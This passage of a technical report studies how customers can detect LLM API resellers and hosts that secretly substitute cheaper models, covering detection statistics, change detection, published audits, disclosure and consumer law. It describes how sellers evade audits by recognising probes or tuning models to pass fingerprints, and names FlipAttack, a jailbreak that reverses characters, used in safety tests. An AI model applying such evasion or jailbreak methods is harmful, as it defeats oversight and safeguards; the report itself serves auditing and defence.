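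A dishonest seller has good reason to route by length. At the March 2026 prices used earlier, substituting GLM-4.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 saves the seller 10.4 cents on a request with 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, but less than a twentieth of a cent on a test question with 50 input tokens and 10 output tokens. A seller who substitutes only on long requests therefore keeps almost all the profit and answers most published probes with the genuine model, without having to know that anyone is testing.

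Routing by content can also make an honest service look dishonest. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own platforms on 6 August 2026, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a while, the same question could trigger the classifier on one platform but not on another. Suppose an auditor built a KBF fingerprint, which includes chemistry and biology questions, on Anthropic's platform that week. A reseller that bought Fable through Amazon and had set up fallback might then have returned Opus's answers to some of those questions. KBF could have flagged the reseller for substitution, although the auditor could have traced the mismatch to fallback from the model field if the reseller passed it on.

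Some probes can also cause the rerouting that the auditor then reports. LLMmap's candidate questions included harmful requests. Under the Codex rules of early 2026, several such questions could have moved the auditor's whole account to GPT-5.2, so every later probe would have measured the wrong model.

Two accounts can get different models even when they send identical prompts. OpenAI warns that an alias for its cybersecurity models can point to different models depending on the access it has approved for the customer. Fang and colleagues assume that a dishonest relay might also route by account, load or time of day. Such a relay might serve the genuine model to new customers, who are still comparing sellers, and a cheaper one to customers who stopped checking months ago. An auditor using a new account would then get only the genuine model.

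### How many accounts and sessions

Suppose a seller sends all requests from 5% of its accounts to another model. An auditor with one randomly chosen account has a 95% chance of holding one that gets the genuine model, and then even 10,000 queries won't reveal anything. The chance that $n$ random accounts all get genuine service is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. In general, if the seller reroutes a share $a$ of its accounts, a 95% chance of including at least one requires

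$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-a)}$$

Testing more accounts also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, an honest seller has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 59 tests. To keep the overall rate at or below 5%, the auditor can set each test's false-alarm rate to 5% divided by the number of accounts.

| Share of accounts rerouted | Accounts needed | False-alarm rate allowed per account |
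|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 0.36% |
| 10% | 29 | 0.17% |
| 5% | 59 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.02% |

Under the squared law, the stricter limit for 59 accounts roughly doubles the number of requests each account must send. KBF's test of Opus cost 24 cents, so the queries for 59 tests of twice that length would cost only about $28.

The hard part is getting accounts that represent the seller's customers. If one auditor opens 59 accounts in the same week, they represent only new customers, and the seller could link them by payment card or network address and treat them all as one customer. A better sample would come from existing customers who agree to run the test under their own keys.

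Sessions cause a similar problem within a single account. If the seller chooses a model at the start of each session and keeps it, 80 queries in four sessions give only four observations of the routing. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the chance that all four sessions get the genuine model is $0.7^4$, or 24%. The test then has no substitute answers to detect, so it will miss this seller about a quarter of the time. If the seller chose independently for each query, the chance that all 80 would get the genuine model would be less than one in a trillion.

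The auditor needs nine sessions to bring the risk of missing the substitute entirely below 5%. For cases in which queries in the same session are related but not identical, survey statisticians use an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of queries, $k$ is the number per session, and $\rho$ measures how correlated routing choices are within a session, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when one model serves the whole session. With 80 queries in sessions of 20, the effective sample size is 4 when $\rho = 1$ and about 17 when $\rho = 0.2$.

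The published detection rates for partial substitution don't account for this. Zhang and colleagues assume that the seller chooses a model independently for each call, so IRIS's 85% average power with 80 requests at a 30% share would not hold for four sessions. KBF allows the ten questions in one request to share a model but still assumes that the seller routes each request independently.

Honest services also keep routing fixed within a session, as OpenRouter does while a conversation's cache is warm. If a customer of Anthropic's API has fallback turned on, then after a fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a code calculated from its earlier text, and the rule applies across the customer's whole organisation. An auditor who resends the same opening with another key from that organisation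 may therefore see the stored routing choice rather than a new one.

Sending the 80 queries in 80 separate sessions solves the problem at no extra cost. But a seller might switch models only after a conversation becomes long and expensive, so it makes sense to keep a few long sessions as well.

### Designs that cover more of the routing

The simplest improvement is to send the same probes from two accounts at the same moment. If the answers come from different distributions, neither the time of day nor a recent update that reached everyone can explain the difference. This comparison doesn't require a trusted reference, so it can be used on a developer's own API. However, it can't show which account got the genuine model, or whether either did. If a router picks among several hosts, the auditor also has to pin both accounts to the same one. Otherwise their answers may differ by chance even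 if the service treats them alike.

An auditor can test regions the same way, keeping the account type and time fixed. An auditor who changes the region, account and hour together may find a difference but won't know what caused it. Two account types, two regions and two times of day make eight combinations, which is few enough to test them all. Any region that gets different answers is then worth testing with a larger sample.

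Probes should resemble the work the customer is paying for. A law firm could test with long contracts, and a software company with code and tool calls. Such probes cover the part of $\epsilon(x,u,t)$ that matters to the customer, and they are harder for the provider to recognise as tests.

The best way to disguise a test is to use the customer's own traffic. A company that buys Opus through a reseller could pick 1% of its requests at random, send the same prompts to Anthropic, and compare the two sets of answers. The reseller can't recognise the test requests if the company picks them only after receiving the reseller's answers. If the company sends 100,000 requests a month like the 2.25-cent example from earlier, the 1,000 official copies cost $22.50.

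Besides costing money, this method requires the company to share its data with a second firm, unless the model is open and the company can run the reference on its own hardware. The copied requests need the same settings and conversation history as the originals. Ordinary prompts also distinguish models less sharply than specially chosen probes, so the test needs more answers to reach the same power.

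Time is the easiest condition to test. Suppose a relay runs short of genuine accounts for two hours every evening and substitutes a cheaper model until it finds more. An audit at one random moment has an 8% chance of falling in that window. After a month, an auditor who sends eight probes at a random minute of every hour would have 240 answers for each hour of the day, and could compare the evening with the morning.

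### Detecting a change

Full audits are too expensive to repeat every hour. At 67 cents each, hourly KBF audits of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $480 a month. Change detection, which compares an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior, is cheaper. It can't show that the endpoint ever served the advertised model, but auditors can use it to decide when to run a full test.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the log-probabilities that some services return with their answers. The auditor repeatedly sends a short prompt, requests a single output token, and averages the log-probability of each token the service reports across requests. Rounding makes the values vary slightly between requests, but their average stays stable as long as the model and its configuration don't change. A permutation test checks whether the average has changed.

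Suppose a token's log-probability averages −1.20, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between calls, and the average then shifts to −1.21. About 90 requests before the change and 90 after it are enough to detect the shift with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% each. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 250,000 answers to detect the matching fall in this token's share, from 30.1% to 29.8%, even if the original share were known exactly.

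This sensitivity makes the method cheap. Chauvin and colleagues, who invented it, report that it detects changes as small as a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a 10-token prompt with a one-token answer costs $0.000075. Sending 100 such prompts an hour would cost about $5.40 a month.

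For the many services that don't return log-probabilities, the same group developed B3IT in 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a test based on low-temperature "border inputs", which are prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. To find them, the auditor can send many short prompts several times each at a very low temperature and keep those that return more than one first token.

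The temperature formula from the start of the report explains why these prompts are useful. If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by $d$, and all other tokens are much less likely, the higher-scoring one appears with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

When two tokens have exactly tied scores, each appears half the time. If a small change to the model moves the scores apart by 0.02, the leading token's share rises to only 50.5% at a temperature of 1, and detecting that would take more than 100,000 requests. At a temperature of 0.01, the share rises to 88%, and about 13 requests are enough if the auditor already knows the original share. A low temperature amplifies small changes on prompts where the top tokens are nearly tied, while on other prompts the model just repeats the same token.

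Chauvin and colleagues report that B3IT costs about 30 times less than existing methods and performs about as well as the best tests that use log-probabilities. Border inputs were easy to find for models that answer immediately, but they are harder to find for reasoning models, because these write a long and variable chain of hidden text before the first visible token.

The method that magnifies small differences also magnifies harmless ones, including the effect of batch size on near-ties described earlier. Comparing an endpoint with its own past removes any quirk that stays constant, but a new graphics processor or a software update can still set off an alarm. An alarm from either method therefore shows only that something has changed.

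Frequent testing requires a stricter threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests would produce about 36 false alarms a month. A rate of one in 10,000 would produce one false alarm about every 14 months. A seller who switches back and forth between two models might trigger many alarms in a day, and the timing of those alarms could reveal the rule for switching. But short, fixed prompts from one account won't reveal a switch that affects only long requests or other customers.

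### When the seller recognises the probes

A seller who recognises every probe can pass any black-box test, meaning any test that relies only on the service's responses. The seller forwards the probes to the genuine model and answers everything else with the substitute. The auditor then receives answers from the same distribution as an honest seller would provide, so the test flags both sellers equally often. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags the dishonest seller only 5% of the time, however many queries the auditor sends.

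Fang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for KBF. Extra latency could still reveal that probes were diverted to another company's servers, and the audit tool GateScope records latency and cache signals. But a reseller that already gets some answers from the genuine model could forward the probes along its normal route.

Most sellers would recognise probes imperfectly. Suppose a seller substitutes a share $\epsilon$ of requests but sends any probe it recognises to the advertised model. If it recognises a share $r$ of the probes, a share $\epsilon(1-r)$ of them reaches the substitute. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$, that is 3% of the probes instead of 30%. The auditor then needs ten times as many requests if some of the substitute's answers identify it, and a hundred times as many if the two models differ only in how often they give each answer.

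A seller who forwards every suspicious request to the genuine model also pays for genuine answers to real requests that look like probes. This cost deters very little if the probes are short factual questions, because genuine answers to those cost almost nothing. It deters far more if the probes look like 20,000-token requests, because the seller pays an extra 10.4 cents to answer each one honestly. Long probes are also expensive for the auditor, who would pay about $22 to send 200 of them to Opus.

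A seller may not even need to recognise the probes. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a weaker model can be tuned to pass fingerprint audits. Checking a random sample of real requests after the answers have arrived is a stronger defence against both tactics. The seller can't send only the checked requests to the advertised model, and a substitute tuned to pass known probes would also have to imitate that model on the customer's own work.

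## What have audits of gateways, resellers and hosts found?

The published audits of real services found some serious problems, even though they relied on test questions that a seller could have recognised. Results differ a lot between resellers, commercial gateways and hosts of open models, and the evidence that a model other than the advertised one answered is much stronger in some cases than in others.

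### Shadow APIs

A shadow API is a reseller that hides its upstream route and sells models in regions where their developers don't. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study from the CISPA research centre in Germany, measured how much researchers use these services. It started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 (23%) used a shadow API. Searching GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses brought the totals to 187 papers and 17 services. The 23% figure is the better guide to how common the practice was, because the 187 papers came from a search for known addresses.

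The team tested three of the 17 services, which it calls A, E and H. It chose them because they were popular and offered all the models it wanted to test. It tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. Between September and December 2025, LLMmap, the eight-question fingerprint, matched 11 of the endpoints to a model other than the advertised one. The study reports this as 45.83%, which is a share of the endpoints tested at these three services, not of the whole shadow market.

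The 11 mismatches don't all fit the story of a seller cutting costs.

| Closest match | Endpoints | Advertised model and match |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model from another developer | 4 | GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B (A, E); GPT-4o-mini as Qwen2.5-7B (H); DeepSeek-Chat as Gemma-2-9B (H) |
| Same developer's model without reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner as DeepSeek-Chat (A, H) |
| Older release | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-V3-0324 (A) |
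| Newer or more expensive model | 4 | Gemini-2.0-flash as Gemini-2.5-flash (A, E); GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o (A); GPT-5-mini as GPT-5 (H) |

Service E, in the last row, charged $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.29 per million output tokens for Gemini-2.0-flash. It seemed to be serving Gemini-2.5-flash, for which Google charged $0.30 and $2.50. At Google's prices, E would have lost money on every answer, so saving money doesn't explain this result. E may have had cheap access to the newer model, or the fingerprinting test may have misidentified a related model as Gemini-2.5-flash.

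Some of the four matches to cheap models may also be wrong, because LLMmap returns the closest model in its database even when the match is poor. Three of the four endpoints were further from the recorded signature of the model they matched than any official endpoint was from its own. They could be serving a model missing from the database, or the advertised model with unusual settings.

The GPT-5 results are the strangest. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, the models that services A and E sold as GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below OpenAI's API. GLM-4-9B, the suspected substitute, could hardly have scored that high, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.3% when the team tested it directly. The evidence against service H's GPT-4o-mini is much stronger. Its answers were fairly close to Qwen's recorded signature, its AIME score fell sharply, and Model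 Equality Testing flagged it on both mathematics and science questions.

To check its methods, the team built six endpoints, three honest and three with a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of decisions and missed the substitutes in 5%. For Model Equality Testing, the figures were 4.7% and 18.7%. At a 3% error rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false match on average, so chance alone can't explain the 11 reported. But the check varied only the model, not the settings, and Fang and colleagues found that changed settings often make LLMmap flag honest endpoints. Most of the 11 endpoints probably did behave differently, but the names of the supposed substitutes seem much less certain.

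The largest loss of quality occurred at three shadow endpoints that the fingerprint test, LLMmap, identified as Gemini-2.5-flash. They averaged about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, while Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%. On a test of legal reasoning, they scored 40 to 43 points below Google's model.

The researchers suggest that the services may have switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but the token counts they report fit this explanation poorly. On AIME, the length of the answers from two of the services varied roughly twice as much as Google's, which would be odd if the model had stopped reasoning. All three services also agreed with Google's medical answers at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. Three sellers degrading the model independently would be unlikely to get such similar results. A shared supplier or a common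 technical fault, such as cut-off answers, seems more plausible.

### What this means for published papers

The study didn't rerun the experiments in any of the 187 papers, so it doesn't show which results are wrong. It also tested three services in late 2025, while many of the papers used shadow APIs earlier. Whether a service passed or failed in November 2025 may not reflect which model it delivered a year before.

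Neither the researchers nor the readers of these papers can show which model produced the results. This matters most when the claim is about the model itself, such as its score on a test. If the researchers only used the model to write training examples and then measured their own system separately, a substitution would weaken the conclusion less, but it would still make the work hard to reproduce.

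Using a shadow API is especially risky for safety research. The CISPA team tried to get harmful answers from Gemini-2.5-flash with FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its characters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers from Google's API scored 0.90 for harmfulness, and those from the shadow APIs about 0.67. A researcher using a shadow API would have judged the model safer than it was. Shadow APIs can also make a model look less safe. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.05 through service A and 0.01 through OpenAI's API.

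A quick benchmark check might not have distinguished Qwen2.5-7B from GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on difficult science questions and GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%, but on AIME math problems they scored 3.3% and 14.4%, respectively.

The best remedy is to rerun the important experiments through the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* assumes, for illustration, that this would take $50 to $500 in API charges and about 40 hours of work per paper. Testing the original endpoint can't replace a rerun, because the endpoint may have changed since the experiments, and four of the 17 services have closed. Authors who can't rerun anything should at least name the service they used and attribute the results to it.

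For new work, the study recommends recording the endpoint's full address, the model version, the date and the price tier, and keeping the raw responses. It also recommends testing an endpoint before the experiment and repeating a few probes every day or every few thousand requests. The team has been notifying researchers whose papers were affected, and presents the notices as warnings rather than accusations. That seems fair, since no norm required such checks when most of the papers were written.

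### Commercial gateways

Lin and colleagues built GateScope, a tool that makes four kinds of measurement, and used it to audit ten commercial gateways that sell access to several developers' models through one account.

GateScope asks a model 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography to identify it. The model must list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. Software then records features of the response, such as whether the answer is right, the number and length of its steps, and whether it uses mathematical notation. GateScope has a separate classifier for each of 24 models, trained on answers from the developers' own APIs. Each classifier predicts whether a response came from its model.

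The classifier recognised 97% of official GPT-5 responses. Nine gateways sold GPT-5, and the classifier recognised between 89% and 97% of the responses from five of them. For the other four, it recognised 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%.

These percentages aren't the share of requests that GPT-5 answered, because a hidden prompt could also change the length or format of genuine answers. The gateway that scored 13% also scored only 38% to 63% on the 13 other models tested there, including GPT-5-nano, which is so cheap that replacing it would save almost nothing. Something that affects all of this gateway's traffic, such as an added prompt, could explain the pattern, but so could sending a share of all requests to one substitute.

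The gateway that scored 35% on one model looks more suspicious, because it also scored only 39% on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, but 78% to 90% on all the others. A hidden prompt applied to every model would be unlikely to affect just two so badly. Fang and colleagues adapted GateScope and found no false alarms when they compared each of 12 models with itself, but they didn't test it under changed settings.

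GateScope also holds a 25-turn conversation to check whether a gateway changes models or drops earlier text. The user tells the model that it is a toy expert whose favourite toy is LEGO. After some unrelated discussion, the user changes the favourite to Transformers, and at the end asks the model for its profession and favourite toy. During the session, GateScope counts the different system fingerprints (the configuration codes described at the start of the report) and records the cache rate, which is the share of input tokens that the service had already processed and saved. A change of model would normally produce a new fingerprint and lower the cache rate, because the new model would have to process the earlier text again.

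OpenAI's own GPT-4o passed every memory check in all five runs, with one fingerprint and a cache rate of 48.7%. The worst gateway passed the second-to-last check in only one of five runs and the last check in only two. It showed four fingerprints and had a cache rate of 4.2%. The same gateway scored 48% on GPT-5, so it is reasonable to suspect substitution. Spreading requests over several accounts could also produce the low cache rate and perhaps the extra fingerprints. It wouldn't cause the failed memory checks, but cutting old text from the conversation would.

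The memory test doesn't work equally well for every model. OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini passed the second-to-last check in one of five runs and the last check in two, while one gateway passed each check four times.

To check billing, GateScope multiplies the token counts a gateway reports by the gateway's published prices and compares the result with the actual charge. Eight of the ten gateways charged the expected amount for GPT-4o, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more.

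A gateway can pass this check and still overcharge, because the check relies on the gateway's own token counts. One of the eight gateways reported 365,097 output tokens for the standard conversations, while OpenAI reported 201,060. The gateway's bill matched its own count exactly, so its billing gap is zero. The difference in tokens could be due to a wordier model, different settings or an inflated count.

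GateScope's last measurement is latency, the time a response takes. Large variations could indicate switching between models, though busy servers cause them too. On GPT-4o's mathematics questions, one gateway's fastest and slowest published times are both 2.24 times OpenAI's. Each of the other gateways also has a single multiple for both times, and the same is true of the other types of question. Independent measurements would almost never produce this pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it. The latency results are therefore unusable for now, and the study's other numbers deserve some extra caution.

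### Resellers of Claude and GPT

Fang and colleagues used KBF, the test based on facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, on eleven relay platforms and reported detailed results for six.

| Advertised model | Flagged on six platforms | Flagged on all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 11 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 13 | 0 of 16 |
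| Total | 7 of 28 | 12 of 42 |

Six of the seven flags in the detailed results are for Claude models. Opus and Sonnet were the most expensive models in the audit, so replacing them saves the most money. As the earlier comparison of seven platforms showed, the cheaper price tiers for these models also had a higher average mismatch rate, about 16% compared with 5% to 8% on the more expensive tiers.

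The flags vary widely in strength. On one platform, the answers differed from the stored ones 47.9% of the time for Opus and 43.8% for Sonnet, while the genuine models gave inconsistent answers only 4.3% and 1.3% of the time. A different model produces rates like these, and the team repeated the measurement in three rounds. Two of the other Opus flags came from mismatch rates of 8.2% and 9.0%, close to the threshold. Either occasional substitution or an unusual configuration could explain those rates.

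In the most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold one or both of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared each relay's accuracy with the official API's.

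Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The worst relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while the official service got them all right.

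Passing this audit is fairly weak evidence that a relay delivers the model it advertises. In simulations, the audit raised a flag only 4% of the time when a quarter of Astra's answers were replaced with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, and 78% of the time when half were replaced.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time, and two failed only the second. One relay that charged the official price matched Astra's accuracy in the first round but fell 25 points short in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This would be expected if an older model had started answering some of the requests.

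Other results suggest changes to the request rather than the model. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one Astra question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, two relays reported 4,416 tokens and a third reported 4,418. Either a long hidden prompt or false accounting would explain the extra tokens. One of the five relays let the researchers check its bill, which included them.

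All five relays failed the accuracy test in both rounds, so hidden instructions may partly explain their poor answers. The relay with the surplus of about 60,000 tokens wrapped its requests in what looked like a coding program's instructions. It could have been reselling access meant for such a program, though the study doesn't establish that.

Four of the relays had nearly the same surplus for Astra, about 4,200 tokens, so they may well buy from the same supplier. If they do, they are closer to one case of bad service than to four, which weakens the comparison between cheap and expensive relays.

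Four relays also returned a total of 30 calls to a tool, even though the requests had forbidden tool use. None did so in the second round. The researchers never ran the calls, but a customer's program might have.

### Hosts of open models

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". Most models usually give similar answers, but each has a few unusual favourites. For example, one model keeps saying "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, where others say "lavender".

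A model's profile records how often it gave each answer to each of 96 questions, usually over eight attempts. Suppose an endpoint gives answer $a$ to question $c$. Each candidate model $m$ then receives the score

$$\ln\frac{n_m(c,a)+0.1}{N_m(c)+0.1\,V_c}$$

Here $n_m(c,a)$ is how often the model gave that answer in its profile, $N_m(c)$ is its total number of answers to the question, and $V_c$ is the number of different answers across all models, plus one. The method adds the scores over all answers and picks the model with the highest total. The 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling a model out.

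If $V_c$ is 20 and a model returned "petrichor" in six of eight answers, the fraction is $6.1/10$, or 0.61. For a model that never returned it, the fraction is 0.01, so one "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. With 40 answers, the method identified the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. An auditor can also read the answers behind a decision, which is harder with most classifiers.

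Parikh pinned requests to 104 endpoints on OpenRouter in October 2026 and could score 96 of them, covering 13 open models. The audit cost $7.20. The advertised model was the best match for 92 of the 96 scored endpoints.

A separate peer test compares each endpoint with other hosts of the same model on the same day. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets contain the same answers in the same proportions and 1 when they have no answers in common. A permutation test checks whether the divergence is larger than expected by chance. The comparison doesn't need a trusted reference, but it works only if most hosts serve the model properly.

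The peer test flagged 22 endpoints, including the four that didn't match their advertised model. The other 18 did match, so they probably served the right model in a different way from their peers. For example, some hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash had reasoning switched on and others didn't. The test can also flag an endpoint because one of its peers serves the wrong model, which happened to both endpoints that matched Llama 4 Maverick.

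The strongest evidence of substitution in any of these audits concerns the endpoint that advertised Llama 4 Maverick. Its one-word answers matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. Two of three replies identified the model as Gemma 4. Its token counts for three test messages were 20, 43 and 24, the same as Gemma's, while Maverick's were 15, 40 and 21. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter sent four of ten unpinned Maverick requests to what looked like this endpoint.

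The other three mismatches are less clear:

- An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 resembled the older Kimi K2. Other hosts' K2.5 endpoints also resembled K2 when Parikh switched off their reasoning, so this host was probably running the right model without reasoning.
- Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 resembled a newer Mistral release in two of three runs. Mistral may have redirected the name, or a fixed 12-token addition to each request may have changed the answers.
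- An endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash resembled Qwen in one run and Grok in two others. It reasoned at far greater length than its peers, and it probably wasn't running the advertised weights, but nobody has identified the model.

It is good news for customers that 92 of 96 endpoints matched, but the method picks only the single best match, so it could easily miss a host that substitutes another model for a tenth of its requests. It also can't confirm that a host uses full precision.

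Developers have a reason to check hosts, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, publishes a vendor verifier that sends the same requests to different hosts and to Moonshot's own service. It compares when each calls a tool and whether the calls have the correct format. A host could fail because of a faulty parser or a substitute model, so the verifier measures how well a host serves Kimi rather than which weights it runs.

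### Comparing the markets

| Audit | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Real Money, Fake Models* | 24 endpoints at 3 shadow APIs | 11 matched another model |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 commercial gateways | 13–97% of GPT-5 responses recognised |
| Fang and colleagues | 42 endpoints at 11 relays | 12 differed from the reference |
| Wu and colleagues | 36 combinations at 20 relays | 14 differed in the first round |
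| Parikh | 96 endpoints for 13 open models | 4 matched another model |

The figures in the last column can't be compared as rates of cheating, because the tests measured different things. The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints and the IRIS comparison of hosts tested for any difference in the answers, and found many. Parikh tested only which known model each endpoint resembled most, and for 96% it was the advertised one. Hosts of open models often serve the same model differently, but there is little evidence that many hosts substitute another model.

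Resellers look worse, as several gave answers so far from the official ones that they may well have served another model, particularly for Claude. For most of the flagged resellers, though, hidden prompts are also a plausible explanation, and no reseller audit has evidence as complete as that in the Gemma case. The gateway results fall in between, with two or three suspicious gateways and about as many that closely matched the official service.

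None of these samples represents its whole market. The CISPA team picked services popular in research code. Wu and colleagues found their first relays by asking chatbots for recommendations, required them to have an English website and accept cards or PayPal, and added more cheap relays after a pilot. OpenRouter is a large router that monitors its hosts, so they may behave better than hosts elsewhere.

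The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which appear in the older audits, are now several generations behind. Seven of Wu and colleagues' 35 verdicts changed in about two weeks.

Most of the audits withhold the sellers' names, which protects the researchers from disputes and the sellers from false accusations. But it also means that customers don't know which relays to avoid, and other researchers can't repeat the test on the same service. Parikh's paper doesn't name hosts either, but the published transcripts do. Parikh reported the Gemma finding to the host and OpenRouter on 14 October. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick and didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint.

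## What can sellers disclose or prove so that customers need not guess?

In the Llama 4 Maverick case, customers could only compare the host's claims with a few token counts. More disclosure would help, but customers would still have to believe the seller. Contracts and consumer law increase what a seller stands to lose by making a false statement. Technical proofs greatly reduce the need to trust the seller, but none eliminates it.

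### Naming the model, host and precision

Ideally, each response would identify the model that produced it, the host, the precision and the reason for any switch. OpenRouter already names the model, and its endpoint names can include other details. For example, `baseten/fp4/us` means that Baseten hosts the model in the United States using 4-bit floating-point weights. But endpoint names don't always include the precision, and OpenRouter accepts "unknown" as a precision level.

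Another router, Inworld's, includes a list of attempts in its responses, according to the company's *Provider Routing*. With such a list, the customer in the earlier timeline could have seen that the router tried two hosts of model A before switching to model B.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a blocked request to Fable 5 returns an explicit refusal that identifies the safety classifier responsible. But the refusal arrives with the success code 200, so a program that checks only the code would mistake it for an answer.

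Customers also need to be able to choose an error over a fallback. Anthropic's API returns an error by default. If a customer turns fallback on and lets Anthropic pick the second model, a refusal still stands when the company recommends no substitute for that type of request. This rule suits anyone who needs one particular model.

The same setting can have different effects on different services. On OpenRouter, `ignore` excludes hosts that the customer doesn't want. On Inworld, using `ignore` without a list of models makes every model it doesn't exclude a possible fallback, even when `allow_fallbacks` is false. A developer who moved from OpenRouter to Inworld and kept the same settings could start receiving answers from models they never chose.

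Sellers that redirect an old model name to another model need to announce the change where customers will see it. xAI and DeepSeek announced their redirections on web pages, which programs calling the model don't check. Including a warning in every response to requests that use the old name, for some weeks before the change, would reach more of the people affected.

A dishonest seller can falsify all of these disclosures, but they still help customers of honest sellers, and a specific false statement is easier to challenge than silence.

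### What the contracts promise

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 31 August, offer the service "as is", disclaim all warranties, and disclaim liability when a model provider's actions degrade or modify a model. These clauses contain no promise that the named model will answer.

OpenRouter caps its liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Disputes go to individual arbitration or a small claims court, and customers give up class actions. The class action waiver may matter most, because a customer who lost 2 cents on each of 1,000 requests is unlikely to start an arbitration over $20, even if thousands of others lost the same amount.

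Large customers get somewhat more protection from OpenRouter, which warrants in its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) that its service will work as its documentation describes. According to the documentation, model fallback uses the customer's own list of models, so an enterprise customer could argue that a silent switch by OpenRouter breaches the contract. The remedy is modest, because OpenRouter has 60 days to correct the problem, and if it can't, the customer may leave and recover prepaid fees for the remaining term.

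This warranty offers the least protection against substitution by model providers, which is the hardest kind to detect. The agreement says that these providers are not OpenRouter's subcontractors, so OpenRouter doesn't take responsibility for what they do. OpenRouter also doesn't warrant that information provided through the service is accurate, which presumably includes the numerical precision a provider says it uses.

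Contracts can also discourage audits. OpenRouter's ordinary terms forbid opening several accounts to get around usage limits, and they require approval for "red teaming" (attempts to compromise a model). A test that uses ordinary questions seems to break neither rule. But the enterprise agreement forbids customers to inspect or analyse the service beyond what their licence allows, which could make a cautious legal department reluctant to approve an audit.

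A better contract would specify the model version, the lowest acceptable precision and the permitted fallbacks, and give the customer a right to test the service and publish the results. It would also set the compensation the seller owes for each answer that came from another model. A large buyer may be able to negotiate these terms, but customers who sign up with a credit card can't.

### When an undisclosed switch is unlawful

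In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

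A reseller that advertises Claude Opus, charges for it and secretly answers with GLM-4.7 seems to meet every element. The reseller states in its price list that the customer is buying Opus, a reasonable customer has no reason to doubt it, and the price depends on which model is named.

A disclosed fallback is much harder to challenge as deceptive. If the customer agreed to a second model, and the response and the bill both identify it, the substitution isn't misleading. But the customer has to see the disclosure. The FTC considers the overall impression, so a sentence deep in the terms saying that models may vary probably wouldn't excuse a price list that advertises Opus.

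An undisclosed 8-bit copy is harder to judge. If the host advertised 16-bit weights, it made a false statement. If it said nothing about precision, the FTC would have to show that reasonable customers expect more than 8 bits and care about the difference.

A contract's "as is" clause doesn't bind the FTC. But customers can't sue under section 5 of the FTC Act themselves, so those who want a refund have to rely on the contract or state law.

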